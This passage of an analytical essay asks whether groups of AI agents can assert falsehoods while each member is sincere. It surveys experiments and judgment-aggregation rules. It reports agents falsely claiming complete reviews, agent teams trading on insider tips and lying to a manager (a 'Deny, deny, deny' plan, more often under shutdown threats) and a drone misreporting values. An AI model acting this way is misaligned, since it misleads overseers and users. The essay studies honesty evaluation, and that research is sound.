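The experiment closest to the case of the backups is in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied warnings that should stop an action until someone has dealt with a problem. In one task, an agent has to send a summary to an outside company before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved it. A reviewer with all the documents identified the missing approval, a second step turned the review into a handover note, and a final agent acted on the note without access to the documents.

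The reviewer judged correctly in all 1,296 trials of the main experiment, so any later failure followed a correct judgement. When the note carried the warning over in full, the final agent never took the forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2 per cent of the notes no longer worked as a warning, and the final agent took the forbidden action in 31.9 per cent of trials. When the note deferred the approval to somebody else, fewer warnings stopped working (76.7 per cent), but the final agent took the forbidden action more often, in 60.8 per cent of trials.

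Sun and colleagues then took 64 damaged notes and gave each to two different final agents. The agents recognised that something should stop them in only 6.2 per cent of cases, and they took the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent. With the full warning restored to the same notes, recognition rose to 99.2 per cent and forbidden actions fell to zero. This is good evidence that the final agents meant no harm, because they avoided the forbidden action once they knew what the reviewer had found.

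The high failure rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues designed the handovers to produce the kinds of distortion they wanted to study, for example by telling the agent about an existing plan or repeatedly describing the risk as low. In the condition with several rounds of compression, one model wrote all the rounds in a single response. A light summary disabled only a quarter of the warnings and led to no forbidden actions.

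Some of the notes also give reason to doubt that their writers were sincere. In the example of the outside company, the note describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. An agent that had just read and understood that sending was forbidden without approval could hardly believe this. The editor in the backup case is innocent because it never received the finding. If an editor received the finding and rewrote it as a minor point, the failure would lie with that editor, and if it did so knowingly, the system would no longer be a group of sincere agents.

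Giving the last agent access to everything may not solve the problem, because agents don't always use the information they have. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu (2026) studied agents that inherit a conversation containing an out-of-date conclusion. Some smaller models acted on the old conclusion even though the evidence they had contained the right answer, and they did worse than agents that started afresh.

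### Lead agents that speak for their helpers

Many current systems have a lead agent that divides up a job, sends the parts to subagents and reports the result to the user. The lead can look at the files itself, so this isn't a strict chain, but it has the same weakness if the lead just repeats what the subagents tell it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files. One was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted into each model's working memory, and a file counted as read if the agent read a single line of it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In four fifths of those runs, the agents either claimed in their final reports to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the unread files.

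In a further 1,200 runs, agents built on six of the models had to either use subagents or work alone. Teams with subagents were more likely to read every file. But when a team missed something, the lead agent failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of reviews, depending on the model. About half of all incomplete team reviews falsely claimed to be complete.

An agent working alone has little excuse for such a claim, because its own record shows which files it opened. A lead agent may have a better excuse, because it may not have seen the subagents' logs, which Smyth and colleagues used to count the files the subagents opened. If a subagent falsely reports that it has reviewed a folder and the lead believes it, the lead's report is sincere but wrong. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". But their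 test measures whether agents did the work they reported. The case of the backups would need a measure of how often a lead contradicts what a subagent has found, which the test doesn't provide.

For the same runs, the researchers planted faults in files that the agents could open. Agents reported a fault 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8 per cent of the time when they had not.

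Honest-looking evidence can also mislead a reader. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from the version that was running before the fix. A later agent would have seen a real check with a good result and had no reason to doubt it. According to the paper, such a report is often the only account a later agent has of what was done.

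### Agents that discuss their evidence

Two experiments from 2026 split information among agents that then talked to each other. Agents in a discussion hear replies and get several turns, so one that has seen something important can object when the others overlook it, whereas the tester in a pipeline never finds out what the customer was told.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. They broke each one into facts, marked those that could change someone's judgement, and gave each agent some of the facts and a starting opinion. The agents discussed a yes-or-no question for three rounds. In some groups every agent heard all the others, while in other groups messages passed along the branches of a tree or down a line.

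By the end, between about 22 and 72 per cent of the important facts no longer appeared in any agent's contribution, depending on the model and the arrangement. Talking to each other made the agents lose more facts. With GPT-4.1, 67.8 per cent of the important facts in the news stories disappeared when all the agents talked to each other, compared with 19.2 per cent when they restated their views three times without hearing anyone else.

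The facts that remained could also give the wrong impression. A language model acting as judge rated them misleading for 64.5 per cent of the dilemmas and 58.4 per cent of the news stories, even when everything that any agent still mentioned was combined. On Marsili's view, a system that passed such facts on to a user would mislead the user without lying, as the invented e-cigarette company Nicotella does.

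In a separate test, Wan and colleagues took cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and the discussion groups got 19.2 per cent of them wrong. They attribute these errors to the lost facts. But some may have another cause, because a model that judges a case correctly once can get it wrong the next time, and the test excluded every case the single model had got wrong. The agents were also assigned their opening opinions, so their early contributions are poor evidence of what they believed.

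Honest agents did better in *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026). They had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle and back to the pantry. Each of five agents saw only some of the moves, but together they saw enough to work out the answer. Yan and colleagues ran 120 such stories with each of three models, for a total of 360 runs in which every agent was honest. They also ran versions with a deceptive agent. To compare the honest runs with these, they left one agent out of the count and looked for a majority of at least three among the other four.

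Before the agents shared anything, no group had a majority for the right place, and over three quarters of the votes were "unknown". After the agents read each other's statements, about 62 per cent of the groups had a majority for the right place. Three rounds of discussion raised this to 72.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from sharing the evidence. The other 99 groups mostly ended without agreement or with a majority for "unknown", and only a few settled on a wrong place.

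The percentages from these discussions don't apply to pipelines, but the first stage of Yan and colleagues' experiment does help us understand the chain of 14 agents. At that stage, the five agents had enough evidence between them to locate the turnip, but it would be strange to say that the group already knew where it was. If a spokesperson had then guessed that it was in the bottle, the group would have been wrong without lying. A group believes what its members' scattered evidence shows only when some part of the group puts that evidence together, and no part of the 14-agent chain does this.

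Yan and colleagues' agents could also stay honest by answering "unknown", an option many pipelines lack. A writer that must choose between "safe" and "unsafe", and sees only 200 passed tests, will write "safe".

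## How can one tell whether the agents and the group were sincere?

A customer can't tell from a false message alone whether the agents behind it were honest. That requires finding out what each agent took to be true, and then what the group did. Researchers have a workable but seriously limited method for single models. The published experiments on groups mostly detect agents that were insincere from the start.

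### Asking the same model twice

The usual method is to ask a model about the same thing twice, once when it has a reason to lie and once when it doesn't. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 test cases of this kind. Each concerns a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has four steps:

1. The model responds to a "pressure prompt", a task that it could do more easily or more successfully by getting the claim wrong.
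2. It answers a neutral question about the claim three times. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. A second model reads all the replies and records which version of the claim each one commits to, if any.
4. A program compares the reply under pressure with the neutral answers. If they conflict, the model has lied. If the neutral answers conflict with each other, the model has no belief on the matter and can't have lied about it.

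Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the neutral answers with the truth. Among the models of early 2025, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

On MASK's ordinary score, a model with no stable beliefs could never be counted as lying, so it would get a perfect score. MASK's second score avoids this by including only the cases where the testers can identify what the model knows. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives both scores. On the ordinary score, Code World Model was honest about 45 per cent of the time and another open model, gpt-oss-120b, 88.3 per cent.

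Most of the 2026 work reuses this design with small changes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) counts a fact as known only if the model's answers agree across several neutral wordings and match the source text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for any statement that a model believes to be false, whether or not the model means to deceive. MASK's written definition of lying includes an intention to deceive, but its test relies on the scenario to create that intention and doesn't check for it. In practice, MASK and *Telling FIBS* are both close to Marsili's definition.

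It can also be unclear whether a model has asserted anything. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a model that continued a user's draft, which said that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. A detector counted the continuation as an assertion, but MASK's judge found no commitment.

Suppose a developer ran such a test on the three software reviewers, comparing each one's votes on data leaks, old files and attackers with its answers to neutral questions. All three would pass. But the test wouldn't cover the message "the update is safe", because it isn't any one reviewer's answer.

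### How much does an answer reveal?

The method assumes that the neutral answer shows what the model believed when it was under pressure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt this. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, but surrounded its answer with stage directions about the agent's ramrod posture and unwavering eyes. It was probably writing a story in which the agent lies, rather than lying itself.

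A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. They suspect that Gemini had come to believe it, in which case it was not lying when it contradicted its usual answer. If a model is keeping up a lie, asking it more questions in the same conversation may only produce more of the same lie.

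An AI reviewer told to be strict about security might call an update unsafe in that role and safe outside it. The reviewer could be pretending, or it could be sincerely applying a different standard in its role. Neutral questioning should therefore keep the reviewer's standards and evidence the same but remove any reason to please someone.

The evidence is more encouraging on whether models have stable beliefs at all. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they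 had held back. For the most capable models, this number put those answers in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of this predictive power.

Weaker models were less consistent. Many needed more confidence to act when the prompt called the action a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. A developer who builds a panel from small, cheap models therefore has more reason to vary the wording of the questions.

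Even a fairly capable model can change its view as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So a fresh copy of a reviewer may disagree with the copy that voted even if both are sincere. The remedy is to copy the reviewer's conversation just before the vote, then let one copy vote and ask the other the neutral questions.

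Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity, but this can't yet establish whether an agent was sincere. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such readings may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. *Silent Dissent* (2026) finds that some agents that gave in to a majority still represented their original premise internally, though it calls this a represented premise and not a belief.

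### Traders with a cover story

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams deceive more than single agents. In its scenario, an AI system manages a company's investments. Public analysis supports holding a certain firm's stock, but an insider reveals that the firm is about to announce a merger. The system can trade on the tip, which is illegal. It then reports its reasons to a manager, who asks directly whether it knew about the merger in advance.

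In one version, a single agent does everything. In the other, Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena decides and writes the report. Onyame and colleagues ran both versions 14,000 times, using seven open models, four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to shut the system down or a high risk of getting caught.

| | Single agent | Team of three |
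|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in the report, if it had traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when questioned, if the report had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, out of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The teams deceived the manager twice as often mainly because they made twice as many illegal trades. After an illegal trade, a single agent was almost as likely as a team to hide the reason and stick to its story. The threat of shutdown had the largest effect, with 87 per cent of teams deceiving the manager to the end, compared with 36 per cent of single agents.

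A language model scored each run based on the trade, the report and the answer to the manager. One person rechecked 700 runs and agreed with the model's score every time. This is good evidence that the reports were misleading, but the scoring didn't require the model or the person to establish what each agent believed.

The transcripts leave little doubt that the agents knew about the tip. Each agent passed the full history to the next, so Elena had the tip when she wrote the report. In one run, Maya advised the others to "Deny, deny, deny", and Noah wrote that lying was unavoidable. Noah and Elena then told the manager that they had not known about the merger in advance. In another run, the team agreed to claim that it had traded only after the public announcement.

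So these are not sincere agents. If they took the scenario seriously, they lied. They may instead have thought they were playing a part, which is a criticism Smith and colleagues make of an earlier single-agent version, and one of the four sets of instructions does tell the agents to cheat and lie. But if they were acting, they weren't sincerely reporting anything.

The effect of training also suggests that the problem lay in the agents themselves. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading, and the share of teams that deceived the manager to the end fell from 62 to 30 per cent. A further stage, in which a model already trained for honesty guided each one, lowered the share to 15 per cent. Honesty training would not help the software panel, because its reviewers already vote honestly.

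### A relay that changed the numbers

The insincerity is easier to locate in an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Two simulated drones explore a grid whose squares are worth between −1 and 2 points. A coordinator sends the first drone a list of squares with their true values, and the first drone passes the list on to the second, which has no other source of information. The second drone chooses a square, and then the first one does. Both should put the team's score first and their own score second.

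The first drone gave a false value in 72 of 128 reports, with at least one in each of the eight trials. In one round, it reported a 2-point square as worth 0 and a 1-point square as worth 2. The second drone took the 1-point square, and the first took the 2-point square.

Huang and colleagues didn't ask the first drone neutral questions about the values, so some of the errors could be careless copying. For example, one false report made a harmful square look attractive, with no obvious benefit to the first drone. But most of the errors swapped 1s and 2s, as a drone would if it wanted to keep the better squares and still sound credible.

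This case is almost the opposite of the pipeline in which honest agents lost the tester's warning about old backups. Here, one agent had the true values and sent false ones. It sent them to another member, not to an outsider, so the group as a whole didn't assert them.

Checking whether each statement is true can also miss deception. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies coordinated agents that post only true fragments, selected and ordered to lead a reader to a conclusion the evidence doesn't support.

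### An experiment with sincere agents

To find a lie by sincere agents, a researcher would need to show that every agent reported honestly and that the group still stated something it believed to be false. The following design would show both for a panel that reviews software releases against a checklist.

1. Before any run, the researcher writes down what will count as the group's belief. On Lackey's account this depends on the agents' verdicts on the whole release, and on the premise-based account it depends on their verdicts on the checks. Otherwise the researcher could look at the votes first and then choose the belief rule that makes the message a lie.
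2. All the agents review the same release. Just before each one votes, the researcher copies its conversation and asks the copy about every check, about the release as a whole, and about whether passing every check is enough to make a release ready.
3. The researcher repeats the questions in other words and sets aside any run in which an agent's answers don't hold steady or its votes differ from them.
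4. The program combines the votes on the checks and issues its statement, which the researcher compares with the belief fixed in step 1.
5. The researcher shows the agents the statement next to their own verdicts and lets them change it.
6. In some other runs, the researcher claims that there is a mismatch when there is none. Some models back down whenever someone accuses them of inconsistency, and these runs would reveal that.

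The experiment is feasible. On the ten-item checklist considered earlier, three independent agents, each 90 per cent accurate, would produce the unanimous split for about 129 of every 1,000 sound releases. If they shared a single verdict on half of the checks, the number would fall to about 19. If they were near-copies that shared 96 per cent of their verdicts, the researcher would need roughly 90,000 releases to find one case, so the researcher should mix models from different companies.

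Giving each agent different files would produce more splits, but it would also make the result harder to interpret, because separate evidence gives more reason to trust the votes on the checks.

No published study appears to have done all of this. The closest is *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which gave four agents 480 workplace decisions, such as whether to approve a payment or send it for review. Each agent first decided alone. It then saw vague comments that seemed to come from colleagues and hinted at a wrong answer, made a public decision, and guessed what the others privately thought. Finally, it saw the others' private decisions and decided again.

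Accuracy with Qwen-2.5-7B, the most suggestible model, fell from 77 per cent in private to 29 per cent in public, and returned to 77 per cent after the private decisions were revealed. In 47 per cent of its cases, at least three of the four agents were right in private but at most one was right in public.

These groups gave some answers that most members had privately rejected, but only because the members changed their own answers. An agent that had changed its mind no longer rejected the group's answer, and one that was just going along with the others wasn't sincere. The agents also never voted on separate premises, so no combining rule could overrule them.

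The last stage is still a useful test of step 5. After seeing the private decisions, between 62 and 100 per cent of the agents that had abandoned a correct decision returned to it, depending on the model, though some may only have copied the new majority. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate at this stage than it had been after the misleading comments.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) also compares private and public views, in groups of 20 agents. Sixteen of the 20 were prompted to oppose a policy privately, and 64 to 94 per cent of these, depending on the model, failed to oppose it in public. This is pluralistic ignorance among agents that hide their views. In the proposed experiment, the agents would have to form their own views by reading the code, rather than get them from the prompt.

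### What each result would mean

Suppose the panel says "ready" although all three agents consistently say "not ready" under neutral questioning. The table shows how three accounts would judge the panel after step 5. The judgment under Lackey's account is based only on the reasons that support each agent's conclusion. The judgment under joint acceptance is based on the assumption that the agents openly agreed to be bound by the checklist.

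| What the agents do when they see the mismatch | Lackey's account | Premise-based account | Joint acceptance account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop their objections and keep "ready" | Insincere at first, sincere now | Sincere throughout | Sincere throughout |
| Keep their objections and change the message to "not ready" | Insincere at first, sincere now | Sincere at first, insincere now | Sincere at first, and now too if they openly agreed on the change |
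| Keep their objections and leave "ready" in place | Insincere throughout | Sincere throughout | Sincere throughout |

The premise-based account's result in the second row seems absurd, since the agents are correcting a message they all reject. The account could avoid this result only if the discussion also persuaded a majority that the release had failed at least one check. A researcher should therefore ask the agents about the checks again after the confrontation.

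On Marsili's definition, any insincere statement in the table is a lie. Someone who thinks that a liar must be aware of what is being said would count only insincere statements that the agents make, or leave in place, after seeing the mismatch. On Lackey's account, the only such statement is the "ready" in the third row. On the premise-based account, it is the new "not ready" in the second row, and the same is true on the joint acceptance account unless the agents openly agreed on the change. Lackey would also ask whether the agents in the third row left "ready" in place to conceal something. Their messages to each other might show this. If they had agreed on a cover story, they would start to resemble Maya, Noah and Elena, even if none of them wrote a false sentence.

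If the agents drop their objections, it matters whether they were persuaded or just gave in to the majority. To check, the researcher could put the neutral questions to fresh copies that have seen the other agents' reasons but not how many agents held each view. If these copies still object, the original agents probably gave in.

The experiment could show that a group's message contradicts what all its sincere members believe, but not that their shared belief is the group's belief, which is the point the accounts disagree about. To get some further evidence, a researcher could apply Smolin and Wilder's method to the whole panel, giving it a range of decisions about each release, such as whether to install it on the operator's own computers, delay the next one or pay for more tests. If a single degree of belief predicted these decisions and it pointed to "not ready", the message would contradict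 the belief that best explains what the panel does. If it pointed to "ready", the premise-based account would gain support. The method needs a panel that makes such decisions, and many panels only print a message.

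## Which ways of combining judgements rule it out?

Developers don't have to wait for such an experiment, because they already decide how a panel turns its votes into a statement. They can change either the rule that produces the statement or what the statement is about.

### Using one rule for belief and speech

The obvious remedy is for the developer to write an assertion rule that always agrees with the belief rule. How to do this depends on the theory of group belief.

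On the joint acceptance account, the agents could openly agree before each review that whatever follows from their votes on the checks will be the panel's view. If three reviewers then each find a different fault in a release and the program prints "ready", the panel believes what it says. On the premise-based account, the panel believes it even without an agreement. On either account the message is no longer a lie, but the customer is no better informed, because the message is the same as before and all three reviewers still think it is false.

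On summative accounts, and on Lackey's, such an agreement doesn't affect whether the panel's message is sincere. The developer has to change the message instead, by asking each reviewer whether the release is ready and reporting the majority's answer. The panel then says "not ready", which is insincere on the premise-based account. So neither "ready" nor "not ready" is sincere on every account. A developer who doesn't want to rely on a single account needs a panel that can stay silent or give some other answer.

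### Requiring a larger majority

A panel could require a large majority of its members to accept a claim before the panel accepts it. In *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, List (2006) works out how large the majority must be to prevent contradictions. This depends on the size of the largest "minimally inconsistent" set, a set of claims that can't all be true but could be if any one were removed. For example, if a release is ready exactly when it passes two checks, for data loss and security, then "no data loss", "secure" and "not ready" form such a set.

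For a set of *k* claims that can't all be true, the threshold must be higher than (*k*−1)/*k*. If more than that share of the members accept each claim, then fewer than 1/*k* of them reject any given claim, so the members who reject at least one claim make up less than the whole group. Someone must therefore accept all *k*, which a consistent member can't do.

The threshold is more than two thirds for two checks and their conclusion, more than three quarters for three checks, and more than ten elevenths for ten. On a panel of 20 agents, that means 14, 16 and 19 votes. Exactly three quarters isn't enough for three checks. If three reviewers each find a different fault and a fourth finds none, every check passes by three votes to one, but so does the conclusion "not ready".

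In a panel of three, "over three quarters" means all three. The panel accepts "not ready", which is unanimous, but reaches no verdict on any of the checks, because only two members agree on each. It can tell the customer that the release isn't ready but not what is wrong with it. On the premise-based account this answer is still insincere, unless the account also requires a larger majority for believing a premise.

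Requiring unanimity can leave a panel without a verdict on most sound releases. If three independent agents each judge three checks with 90 per cent accuracy, all of them accept a sound release 39 per cent of the time and all reject it 2 per cent of the time. They disagree about the other 59 per cent, so the panel does not say whether those releases are ready.

List also points out that the panel may accept several claims without accepting what follows from them. Suppose eight out of ten agents judge that the release passed the first check and eight that it passed the second, but only six judge that it passed both. With a two-thirds threshold, the panel says that the release passed each check but not that it is ready. If a program derived "ready" from those verdicts, part of the original problem would return. With three checks and a threshold just over three quarters, almost three quarters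 of a large panel could reject the derived "ready". Only a unanimity requirement guarantees that the panel also accepts whatever follows from its verdicts.

The thresholds don't all have to be the same. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives the conditions that a mixture of thresholds must meet. With three reviewers and three checks, the only mixture that answers every question without contradiction requires three votes to pass a check and one to fail it, so every reviewer has a veto. The release then fails all three checks and isn't ready, which matches the reviewers' unanimous verdict. But the panel also says that the release loses data, which two of its three reviewers don't believe, so it now contradicts most of its members on a reason for the verdict instead of on the verdict itself.

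### Deciding questions in a fixed order

A panel can also take the questions one at a time. If its earlier verdicts settle a question, it accepts that answer instead of voting, so it never contradicts itself. Dietrich and List illustrate a problem with this method using a government of three. Most members think a certain country has no weapons of mass destruction. Most also think military action is right if and only if the country has them, and most think action is right.

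If the government starts with the weapons and then considers the principle, it concludes that it shouldn't act. If it starts with the action and then considers the principle, it concludes that the country has the weapons, though two of the three ministers don't believe this. A government that published this conclusion would be in much the same position as Marsili's National Security Council, even if every minister had voted honestly.

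The panel of three release reviewers says "ready" if it leaves the question of readiness until last. If it decides the question earlier, it says "not ready" and must then fail whichever check comes last. Deciding earlier can produce a new statement that every member rejects, even though it seems safer. Suppose Agent 3 finds no faults, and the panel first decides whether the release is ready and then goes through the checks from left to right.

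| | No data loss? | Secure? | Properly licensed? | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panel | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The panel says that the licensing is faulty, although all three agents approved it. Every order produces this kind of result for some pattern of votes, because either "ready" or one of the checks has to come last.

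Dietrich and List prove that if every question has the same threshold and the claims are linked in this way, the order stops mattering only when the threshold is unanimity. They also show that order-dependent rules can reward members for misreporting their judgements. Sincere agents wouldn't misreport, but a developer who trained agents to get particular verdicts could teach them to.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single model that answers several questions about the same case. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true, checks each answer against the earlier ones. If they conflict, the model revises its answers, starting with the newest if possible. The share of cases with consistent answers rose from 56 to 94 per cent, while accuracy on individual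 questions changed little.

This check would have stopped the original message about the release only if the solver also had the reviewers' own verdicts on whether it was ready.

### Choosing the closest consistent verdicts

A program can also list every consistent set of verdicts and choose the one that differs least from the members' own verdicts, without giving any question priority. Slavkovik calls this the median rule. For the three reviewers who each found one fault, the program counts how many of the four answers (three checks and "ready") differ between each possible set and each reviewer's own set.

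| Possible verdicts | Differences from the three reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All checks pass, ready | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| One check fails, not ready | 0 + 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Two checks fail, not ready | 1 + 1 + 3 | 5 |
| All checks fail, not ready | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |

The second row stands for three sets of answers, one for each check that could fail. These are the reviewers' own sets, and they tie at 4 differences. All three include "not ready", so the tie leaves open only which check fails. A program that broke the tie at random might report that the release loses data, although two reviewers disagree. It would do better to report only what the tied sets have in common, which is that the release isn't ready and one of the checks fails. If one of the reviewers finds no faults, as in the previous table, the verdict is tied too, because "ready" and "not ready" can each be part of a set with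 4 differences.

For a single checklist with one conclusion, the median rule never overrules a unanimous answer. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) reports that it can when the questions have more complicated links. In a case adapted from one of the paper's examples, three agents investigate a suspected break-in on four servers, and all three conclude that it happened. They give the same answers about each server.

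| | Was there a break-in? | If so, does this server show a new account or a changed password? | New account? | Changed password? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent 3 | Yes | No | No | No |

If the panel says there was a break-in, its answers to the other three questions must differ from the agents' at least four times per server, or 16 times in total. If it denies the break-in, the "if so" claim counts as true by default, and those differences fall to three per server, or 12 in total. The denial itself adds three more, which makes 15. So the median rule makes the panel deny a break-in that all its members believe happened.

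Two other rules avoid this. The ranked agenda rule adds claims in order of support, starting with the most supported, and leaves out any that would cause a contradiction. Unanimous claims go in first, and they can't conflict, because every member accepts all of them. Nehring and Pivato (2013), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, defend the underlying principle that smaller majorities should give way to larger ones. The other rule, which Slavkovik also describes, adopts all the answers of the member whose answers are closest to everyone else's, so at least one agent believes everything the panel says.

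Both rules can still end in ties, and both can lead the panel to give a reason that most members reject. But if the program asks the members about everything the panel might say, then under either rule the panel never says something they all think is false. The premise-based procedure doesn't ask them about everything the panel might say.

### Publishing the votes

The accounts of group belief disagree about whether the panel thinks the release is ready, but the program can avoid lying without settling that question. It could leave out whether the release is ready and print: "Each check passed by two votes to one. All three reviewers think the release is not ready, because each found a different fault." This message reports only the reviewers' votes and opinions. It is true, and no account implies that the panel believes it is false. If the agents never saw the count, the panel may have no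 view about whether the message is true, but a group lies only when it disbelieves what it asserts.

Publishing only some of the votes isn't enough. The statement "Every check passed by a majority" is also true, but it would mislead customers as Nicotella's advertisement did.

Some systems leave no room for dissent. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a representative agent reads the other agents' responses and is instructed to give "a single, coherent conclusion". For decisions about whether to remove online content, *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) instead treats disagreement as information worth keeping, and records each agent's decision, reasoning, perspective and confidence.

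The reasons behind the votes matter, and a count can hide them. As *DiscoUQ* (2026) points out, two panels can have the same vote split even when the minority has a strong argument in one and a weak one in the other. For the release, a customer would want to know whether the three reviewers had found different faults or the same one.

It also matters when the program collects the votes. In *Silent Dissent*, one small model gave in to the majority on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89 per cent when it couldn't. A count taken after a discussion may therefore show agreement that wasn't there before. The program should record the agents' votes before they talk and publish any later changes separately. It can also instruct them not to withhold dissent. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*,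 found that discussion improved accuracy more when agents were given this instruction.

Even an honest unanimous vote may be weak evidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing agents may not improve uncertainty estimates if the agents have similar biases. Wan and colleagues found that the majority's final position in group discussions usually matched the position the underlying model gave when they prompted it directly. So if all the reviewers are copies of one model, the report should include that fact. It should also give each reviewer's confidence separately, because a combined figure depends heavily on how it is calculated, as it did for the three tobacco directors.

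The main drawback is that the customer has to decide what to do. Many customers won't read a list of votes, and a program that installs updates automatically needs a yes or a no. The program's developer still has to choose a rule for acting on a split vote, but the program can follow it without telling anyone that the release is ready.

### When there is no vote

Agents in a pipeline don't vote, so there are no votes to publish. In the case of the erased backups, the writer never saw the tester's warning, so no voting rule could have helped. The system needs to give the writer the finding itself. Sun and colleagues' experiment with restored warnings suggests that this works, but Hu's agents sometimes ignored evidence they already had, so the system should also check the message before sending it.

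A simple check is to show the draft to the tester and ask whether it is true. If the system has already shut the tester down, it can start a copy from the saved conversation. The tester would object, and the writer could then tell the customer that the update passed all 200 tests but erases old backups.

In a long chain, a program could compare the draft with everything the earlier agents wrote. Comparing two claims at a time isn't enough, as He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*. Three claims can conflict even when any two of them could be true together. For example, one agent might report that the update erases all backups made before March, another that all of this customer's backups date from January, and the writer might then say that the customer will lose no backups.

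The QXR program asks a language model whether groups of claims are consistent, narrows each conflict down to the few claims responsible, and deletes as few claims as it can. It kept more of the valid claims than a model that judged the whole set at once. However, the model's judgements are sometimes wrong, and finding the fewest claims to delete is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set.

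Automatic deletion would also be risky here, because QXR keeps as many claims as possible and so could delete the tester's one warning and keep the writer's message. To prevent a false statement, the system should hold the message back and show the conflict to the writer or a person.

Doubts that fade along the chain need a different check. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates the risk of error at each agent from a signal of its uncertainty, such as its stated confidence or how widely it spread its predictions over possible next words. These estimates could help the chain of 14 agents recognise how doubtful its message was. They wouldn't help in the case of the erased backups, because the tester was sure of its finding and the writer of its message.
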